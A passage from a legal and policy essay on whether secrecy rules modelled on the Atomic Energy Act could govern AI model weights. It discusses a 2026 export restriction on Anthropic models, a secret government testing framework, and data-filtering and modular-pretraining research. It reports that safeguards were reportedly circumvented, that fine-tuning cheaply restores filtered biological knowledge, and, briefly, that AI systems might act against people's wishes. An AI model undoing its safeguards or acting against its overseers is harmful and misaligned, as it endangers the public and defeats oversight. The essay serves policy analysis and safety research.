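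Only press reports describe what triggered the government's action. Chow wrote in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* (2026) that officials had reportedly found ways around the models' safeguards. Anthropic said the letter did not explain the security concern. According to AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), the company agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Anthropic called the episode a misunderstanding.

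The department later allowed Anthropic to release the models to specific trusted partners. On 30 June it ended the restrictions altogether, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026) and Global Trade Alert's *U.S. Administration suspends foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The restrictions had lasted eighteen days, and no court is known to have ruled on them.

The letter applied export controls to customers' access to Anthropic's models as well as to the models themselves, which Mayer Brown calls unprecedented. Anthropic was not sending its weights to anyone. Its customers typed questions and received answers, so a legal challenge would have been less about whether a weights file is speech than about whether people have a right to a model's answers.

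The letter would have fallen well short of Mark and Scher's safeguards. It gave no public standard for approval and, by Anthropic's account, no reasons. The 2018 Act also limits access to a judge by exempting export decisions from the usual court review of federal agencies, although people can still bring constitutional claims. The Ninth Circuit panel had objected to much the same combination in 1999. The government's best answers would have been that the letter controlled a commercial service, not a scientist's publication, and that it was a short emergency measure.

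Nobody seems to have been in a good position to sue. Anthropic needed the department's cooperation. *The Once And Future Fable #5*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the policy analyst Dean Ball asking who outside the laboratories would have standing, the legal right to bring a case. American customers had lost access too, but only because Anthropic could not quickly separate them from foreign ones. A foreign student or engineer living in the United States might have been a better plaintiff, because the letter covered them and they have free speech rights there.

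### A voluntary framework that few have read

Ten days before the letter, on 2 June, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409. It called for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine the most advanced models for security risks for up to a month before release. The White House finished the framework by its deadline of 1 August but did not publish it. According to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026), officials have classified the tests and the thresholds that decide which models qualify, but not the framework itself. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic saw a draft.

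In *The Many Open Questions*, published by the legal site Lawfare in October, Conner (2026) calls this a "de facto" licensing system. He points out that outsiders do not know which models it covers, who may read it, or whether a developer who takes part may still share a model with foreign governments. Its only legal basis is the executive order, and a planned release above a secret threshold triggers a review.

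Conner's label is fair if companies cannot realistically refuse the preview. They can formally refuse, but the June letter showed that the Commerce Department could take a model off the market in an afternoon. Since the summer, companies have also paused cryptography research when the NSA asked. A developer that skipped the preview would be taking a considerable risk.

No court has reviewed the framework, and its voluntary form makes a challenge difficult but not impossible. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission had notified book distributors that certain titles were objectionable and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. The commission claimed the notices were only advice, but the Supreme Court found an unconstitutional system of censorship. The Court applied the same principle in 2024, when it allowed the National Rifle Association to sue a New York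 official for allegedly pressing insurers to drop the group. A developer could use these cases, but it would need evidence of a threat and would have to be willing to antagonise the government.

### Model by model

Most of these controls work differently from born secrecy, which needs no official decision. Fable 5 was unrestricted until the Commerce Department sent its letter, and became unrestricted again when the department reversed its decision. The letter applied only to one company's products, so a rival could have kept selling an equally capable model to foreigners until it received its own letter. In this respect, the 2026 controls are closer to secrecy orders on patents.

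The 2025 rule came closest to a born-secret rule for weights, because it would have covered any closed model above the threshold, whoever had trained it, without an official reviewing the model first. But a developer could have escaped the rule by publishing the weights, whereas publishing born-secret information is an offence under the government's reading of the Atomic Energy Act.

That gap may be closing. In July, Uren (2026) reported in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that both the American and Chinese governments had signalled plans to restrict open-weight models. Washington seemed certain to add some Chinese technology companies to the Entity List, which restricts exports to named organisations, and Beijing was considering export limits on its own companies' models. An Entity List designation would not stop Americans from publishing weights or downloading Chinese ones, so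 it would not test the First Amendment the way a ban on publication would.

The framework is also more secretive than the Atomic Energy Act in one respect. The Act's definition of secret weapons information is public, so Morland's lawyers could at least argue about what "all data" meant. A developer outside the three companies that saw the draft framework may not know whether its next model is above the threshold.

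## Would a born-secret rule work for weights that hold hazardous expertise?

The Commerce Department restricted two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, after customers had started using them. A born-secret rule for weights would apply before anyone outside the company had access to the model. Congress could write such a rule in at least three ways.

A threshold rule would make the weights of every model above some capability level secret from creation until the government cleared them. A testing rule would restrict weights only if tests found hazardous expertise. A research rule would cover ideas instead of files, so new findings about how to build more capable AI would be secret no matter who made them, as new findings about nuclear weapon design are now. Mark and Scher describe licences for models and secrecy for research as paired tools, and compare chips to fissile material and algorithms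 to nuclear science.

The threshold rule would be hard to apply because nobody can tell what a model can do at the moment it comes into existence. Belfield (2024) points out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that governments often learn a model's capabilities only after a developer has trained it, or even released it. They therefore rely on the amount of computing used in training as a proxy, and a threshold rule would almost certainly have to do the same.

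### One release under each rule

Suppose a mid-sized American company trains a general-purpose model with 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> computing operations. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives about the same figure for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The paper is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers fear that AI much smarter than people would cause human extinction. The company's model writes good software, can find some security holes, and knows a lot of virology and textbook nuclear physics. The company wants to publish the weights, along with a paper on a training method it invented.

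The outcome of a threshold rule depends on the number Congress chooses. The January 2025 export rule used 10<sup>26</sup> operations, twenty times what this model needed, so under that threshold the company could publish. MIRI's draft treaty would ban training above 10<sup>24</sup>. If Congress borrowed that figure, the weights would become secret a fifth of the way through training, before anyone had asked the model about weapons. From then on, the company's engineers and the cloud firm storing the file would be handling a legal secret, and outside researchers would need permission to examine the model.

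The line would also go out of date. Scher and colleagues expect models trained with a given amount of computing to become more capable as methods improve, so a fixed line would let through ever more capable models. Moving it could take up to eight months, not counting the time to write the rule. Mark and Scher count up to 90 days for the White House to review a proposed rule, 30 to 60 days for public comment and up to 90 more for a final review. They urge Congress to exempt AI rules from much of this process.

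Small specialised models would not be covered at all. For *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models on protein sequences instead of human language. By a common rule of thumb, the largest needed about 6 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations, about 1/800 as many as the company's model. Yet they warn that someone could misuse such models to help design dangerous new pathogens.

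Under a testing rule, the company would give its model to government testers before release. If the testers found no nuclear secrets and little help with biology, but real skill at breaking into computers, the restriction would cover the whole file, because nobody can simply remove the hacking ability from it. The company could keep the model private or train another one.

The result would depend heavily on how the testers worked. Anyone who downloads weights can fine-tune them (train them further on new material) or connect the model to a search engine. Testers who only questioned the model would underestimate what people could do with it, so they would also have to fine-tune it and give it documents and tools.

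The testing rule would also need to cover the period between the end of training and the test result, or the company could lawfully publish the weights before the result. The Energy Department's regulations address this problem by presuming that new nuclear information is classified until an official rules on it. The same presumption for weights would make every new model secret for a while, though a firm deadline would limit the delay.

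Under a research rule, the company could publish the weights but not the paper. Releasing the weights would still disclose part of the research, because a weights file shows how many layers a model has and how large they are, and developers normally publish the code that runs it. The training method might stay secret, because the file holds only the result of training. Keeping the method secret would slow the company's rivals but would not stop a criminal who downloads the finished model.

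### How weights differ from weapon designs

The example shows several ways in which weights are harder to keep secret than the information Congress had in mind in 1946. The table compares the two.

| | Nuclear weapon design data | Model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Who produces them | Mostly governments and their contractors | Companies, universities and volunteers in many countries |
| How clear the category is | Broad, but experts can recognise a weapon design | Only tests show what a particular file can do |
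| Ease of copying | Easy to copy, hard to use without expertise | Easy to copy, and the copy works as well as the original |
| Whether the hazardous part separates from the useful part | An editor can often cut the secret passages | Partly, if the developer plans for it before training |
| Material chokepoint | Plutonium or highly enriched uranium | Advanced chips, mainly for training |
| Foreign supply | A few states, most of which keep their own secrets | Strong open-weight models, mostly Chinese |
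| Whether anyone can undo a release | No, but building a weapon still takes years | No, and the model works at once |

The difference between who produces model weights and who produces nuclear secrets is smaller at the very top of the AI field. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people do research that matters to frontier AI, fewer than the Manhattan Project employed. But a rule about weights must also cover the far larger number of people who can adapt an existing model.

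A law that declared weights secret would achieve little if foreign spies could copy them from the developer's servers, much as Klaus Fuchs passed on the design of the first atomic bomb. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no AI company met the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, a level meant to stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Companies may have improved their security since then.

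### Can a developer take the hazard out?

A born-secret rule would be much less burdensome if developers could remove a model's hazardous knowledge and publish the rest. Researchers have tried filtering the training data so that the model never learns the subject, and removing the knowledge after training, which they call unlearning.

The best-known test of filtering training data is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). For one version, they removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list related to biological threats, about one document in twelve. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training. The filtered models did much worse on questions used as a proxy for knowledge of biological weapons, and no worse on unrelated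 subjects.

The team then attacked its own models by fine-tuning them on the missing material. Attackers can undo earlier safeguards within several hundred fine-tuning steps or fewer. The filtered models resisted substantially for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times better than the safeguards the team added after training for comparison.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, later made filtering more precise by removing individual tokens instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. On medical text, their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a seven-thousandth of the computing. With whole-document filtering, the equivalent was about a thirtieth. The token-filtered model scored around chance on medical exam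 questions but still did well in biology. It also resisted fine-tuning ten times better than a model treated with a leading unlearning method.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, trained a model on filtered data while also pushing it away from medical knowledge. With one billion weights, this model needed more than twenty times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as a model trained with filtering alone did.

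Even with these multiples, Maiwald and colleagues, some of whom work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, estimate that undoing the protection in *Deep Ignorance* would take less than $100 of rented computing. In their own experiments, they withheld viral proteins from training. The models became worse at predicting viral proteins and stayed about as good at predicting others, but fine-tuning on the withheld proteins restored nearly all the lost ability. For their largest model, with three billion weights, the fine-tuning cost between $47 and $79.

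The cost of restoring a model's knowledge does rise with its size. It was about $15 for a model roughly a fifth as large as the largest one tested. If the cost kept rising in proportion, restoring a model a hundred times larger than the largest would cost several thousand dollars. That might deter a hobbyist, but not a government or a well-funded criminal group. The estimate is uncertain, though, because it extrapolates from small protein models to large language models.

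O'Brien and colleagues accept that 10,000 steps is not many and suggest that finding good training material may be harder. The makers of the material they used reported spending more than $200,000 on it and the accompanying tests. Finding data is hardly an obstacle for proteins, because most of it is public. But Maiwald and colleagues found that a model needed data on a particular family of viruses to predict that family well, and that data on other families was not enough. Secrecy might therefore work better for a small set of hazardous data than for every model that could learn from it.

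Filtering also does little to limit an agent that can search for what it needs. When O'Brien and colleagues gave a filtered model a document containing the answer, the model could use the information. Another safeguard reduced this problem, but no defence they tested withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied documents. They point out that a person who can find the document with a search engine may not need the model at all. That is true of a single fact but less true of a long project that draws on hundreds of papers.

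*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) may be the most interesting result for the law. Its method adds small modules to a model and steers what the model learns about each sensitive subject, such as virology, cybersecurity or nuclear physics, into a separate module. In models of up to five billion weights, deleting a module reduced the model's knowledge of its subject about as much as filtering that subject out of the training data. A single training run produced all the versions of the model, with different modules kept or deleted.

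An ordinary model has no separate part that a law could restrict, but a model that kept its nuclear expertise in a module would. The company in the example could publish the rest of its model and either keep the nuclear module in a secure building or delete it. The module might then be the only part that counts as incorporating Restricted Data under the Atomic Energy Act.

However, Roland and colleagues measured how well their models predicted text on each subject, which is a poor guide to whether a model can break into a computer or solve a new problem in physics. They also tested only a weak attacker, with about half a million tokens of material. Deleting a module might not stop a capable enough model from working out a design from ordinary physics, as the Livermore physicists did.

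O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works well for precise facts that appear in few documents, and badly for tendencies such as being rude or complying with dangerous requests. If so, it should suit parts of biology and some nuclear facts. It seems much less suited to hacking, because a model that learns how software works also learns much of how it fails.

Governments could also use a filtering requirement to remove other subjects. *Position* (2026), a paper about how governments or companies could use alignment techniques for censorship, warns that filters allow targeted suppression of information. Chinese models already avoid some political questions. A law that required developers to filter "all data concerning" a subject would need much tighter wording than the Atomic Energy Act has.

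### Chips and Chinese models

If filtering cannot reliably keep hazardous knowledge out of open-weight models, regulators might instead control a scarce physical input, as they do with uranium and plutonium for nuclear weapons. Belfield thinks chips could be that input, and that their supply is even more concentrated. By his count, each item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list of dual-use goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. He warns that the argument would weaken if algorithms improved a lot or developers learned to spread training over many sites.

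This chokepoint applies mainly to training. Someone who reads a bomb design still has to obtain fissile material, but someone who downloads a model does not have to train it. Running a large model takes expensive hardware, though people can rent it, and smaller models run on a laptop. Khawam (2026) similarly argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, so export controls can work only at the right chokepoints.

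Hedlin (2026) writes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, naming GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8. He wants the United States to develop safer open models of its own. He cites a July 2026 estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that the leading open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities.

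For the company in the example, this comparison could settle whether secrecy is useful. If a Chinese model that anyone can download is already as good at hacking, keeping the company's weights secret doesn't protect anyone. If the company's model is better than every open one, secrecy helps until the others catch up, which would take months on the British estimate. In 1946, by contrast, American officials could hope to keep their lead for years, and the Soviet Union had no interest in publishing bomb designs for the rest of the world.

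China could still change its policy. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that in July President Xi Jinping called for both encouraging open source and ensuring "security and controllability". He thinks Beijing has not yet decided how to balance the two. If China restricted its most capable models, an American rule would become much more useful.

Around the same time, American officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies using Chinese open-weight models. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote in *Our position on open-weights models* (2026) that such bans would not be useful, that Anthropic had never asked for a ban on open-weight models, and that open models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. Some people had accused Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, of wanting a ban to protect its business. Amodei's main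 worry is that authoritarian governments will build more powerful models than the United States, and he says this danger is the same whether or not they publish the weights. A ban on use by American companies would also do little to stop criminals, who could still download the weights.

### The case for acting before release

Supporters of strict controls point out that nobody can recall published weights or stop users from removing the safeguards. Mark and Scher argue that a dangerous open model would "erode resource constraints for dangerous actors" by giving them skills they would otherwise have to learn or hire experts for. They also note that governments tend to regulate a technology after a disaster. The United States created its aviation regulator after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956. Mark and Scher fear that regulating after a disaster would be too late for an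 AI system that people could no longer control.

This is a good argument for testing powerful models before release, but a weaker one for making them all secret, because testing can prevent an irreversible release without assuming that every model is dangerous. The threshold rule would make more sense if testers could not be trusted to find the danger, which is roughly MIRI's position.

Scher and colleagues argue that nobody can reliably tell whether a very capable model has the goals its developers intended. The treaty they propose would therefore regulate how much computing goes into training, regardless of what the model knows about weapons. It would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and require approval for those between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. It would also ban keeping more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside monitored buildings. Sixteen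 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

They add a limit on research because better algorithms would otherwise let developers build more capable models within the computing limits. This is the strongest reason for a research rule. But they don't think the United States could do it alone, and estimate that an American pause might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. They want a treaty led by the United States and China, but admit that the political will for it doesn't yet exist.

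Scher's later paper shows how hard it would be to enforce a rule restricting research. It cites a study of the algorithmic innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of those innovations with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide, and Scher knows of no way to find every group of chips that size in the world. Some important ideas can only be confirmed in large experiments, which would be easier to notice.

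He lists 28 measures that could help, including rewards for whistleblowers, interviews with researchers and government review of papers before publication. He speculatively estimates that making the research illegal would cut the effort going into it to between 1% and 10% of its previous level. The effect would also depend heavily on how much of the research AI systems were doing by then, since they are easier to copy and harder to detect than human scientists.

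Unlike the physicists who sent their fission papers to Gregory Breit's committee in 1940, AI researchers have no shared enemy, and many disagree about whether their work is dangerous at all.

### Is safety a property of the model?

In a 2024 essay, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disputed the assumption behind all of these rules. They argued that safety is not a property of a model, because the same output can be harmless or harmful depending on who uses it and how. Their example is phishing, in which criminals send emails that trick people into giving away passwords. A model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether it is for a marketing campaign or a fraud. They want most defences placed where the attack happens, for example in email filters and web browsers.

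In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue against trying to stop AI from spreading. They think such a policy would be very hard to enforce and would leave the world dependent on a few developers whose failures would affect everyone. They would rather make society better at withstanding misuse. Zhang and Henderson tend toward a similar view of nuclear secrets.

The strength of this argument against secrecy depends on how good the later defences are. They are good against phishing, and even better against a homemade nuclear bomb, because governments guard the fissile material. So the argument is strongest for nuclear weapons, the hazard the born-secret rule was written to control. It is weaker for a pandemic. Vaccines, hospital stocks and checks on orders for synthetic DNA all help, but a new virus could spread around the world before vaccines were ready. The argument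 is also weaker if a model can carry out a whole cyberattack by itself, because that ability looks much more like a property of the model than the wording of an email does.

Secrecy would also make it harder for researchers to find these dangers. The experiments that showed how easily fine-tuning undoes safeguards required access to weights, and O'Brien and colleagues published their model weights so that others could study them. Under a threshold rule, only people with government permission could run such tests on the models that matter most, and they might not be able to publish their findings.

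Researchers already hold some things back voluntarily. O'Brien and colleagues did not release the material they filtered out, and Maiwald and colleagues published their results but kept their weights and fine-tuning code private. Like Szilard's scheme, this works only while researchers roughly agree on the danger, but it lets outsiders see the conclusions.

If the government keeps its AI tests secret, outside developers and scientists cannot point out dangers the tests miss. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that the legal group Protect Democracy requested and sued for information about the government's secret testing framework. It received 132 pages of records, which Marcus says revealed the framework "very partly". *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) argues that any licensing scheme should carry First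 Amendment protections whether or not weights are speech, and clear public standards are among the most important of those protections.

### Did officials threaten to classify the mathematics of AI?

The idea of a research rule entered American politics through the investor Marc Andreessen. On Bari Weiss's podcast in December 2024, he described meetings with Biden administration officials that spring. He said he had told them the government could not lock up AI because universities everywhere teach the mathematics. By his account, they answered that the government had classified entire areas of physics during the Cold War and would do the same to the mathematics behind AI if it decided it had to.

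There is no public transcript, and the administration never confirmed the account. Andreessen did not name the officials, and he had reasons to make them look bad, since he invests in AI start-ups and had endorsed Donald Trump in July 2024. His account also differs from the administration's published policy. That same month, a Commerce Department report advised against restricting open weights for the time being and recommended watching for new risks. An official may still have made the remark in an argument without describing a plan.

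The comparison exaggerates what happened to physics. The government kept its fusion power research secret until 1958, and companies such as KMS Fusion later struggled with what remained classified. But universities kept teaching nuclear physics, and the Atomic Energy Commission released much basic science. The government also had a near-monopoly on nuclear work in 1946, whereas the mathematics of AI is already in textbooks and in software that millions of people use. A rule for AI could therefore cover only new findings, and it would bind only people within reach of American law.

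### Which differences matter for which danger

The main obstacle to building a nuclear weapon is getting the fissile material, so the knowledge most worth guarding is how to produce that material and, in case a group steals some, how to design a weapon. A rule that required testing models only for this knowledge would burden few developers, particularly if they could confine the knowledge to a module and leave that module out. The benefit would probably be small too, but the harm the rule guards against is very large.

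Biological weapons have no equivalent of fissile material, but making them takes laboratory skill, some of it tacit, and it is uncertain how much of that skill a model can teach. The most important questions are whether hazardous knowledge can be separated from the rest of biology and whether it stays out of a model after release. The filtering results are encouraging on the first question but poor on the second, because anyone with the right data can restore the knowledge with few resources. Secrecy may therefore work best for the most dangerous data that are not already public. A rule requiring model testing would also help, but the tests would have to include fine-tuning, and the rule would achieve much less if Chinese developers did not do the same.

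Separating hazardous expertise from the rest of a model looks least promising for hacking, and foreign supply matters most there. The skill is close to ordinary programming, defenders need it to find and repair weaknesses, and Chinese open-weight models are only months behind. Permanent secrecy would mostly hurt defenders. A delay of a few months could still be useful if software companies used it to fix the weaknesses the model had found, and the same reasoning is the best justification for the NSA's pause on code-breaking research. A testing rule with a time limit could provide such a delay, but a born-secret rule would have no natural end.

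MIRI worries about AI systems that act against people's wishes. This hazard cannot be separated from the systems' capability, and it matters little whether the weights contain secrets. The chips needed for training are the most useful chokepoint, as fissile material is for nuclear weapons. A threshold based on computing power therefore makes more sense here than for the other dangers, and so does some limit on research. But the controls would have to cover open models, closed models and secret government projects in both China and the United States, which American law cannot do by declaring information secret at home.
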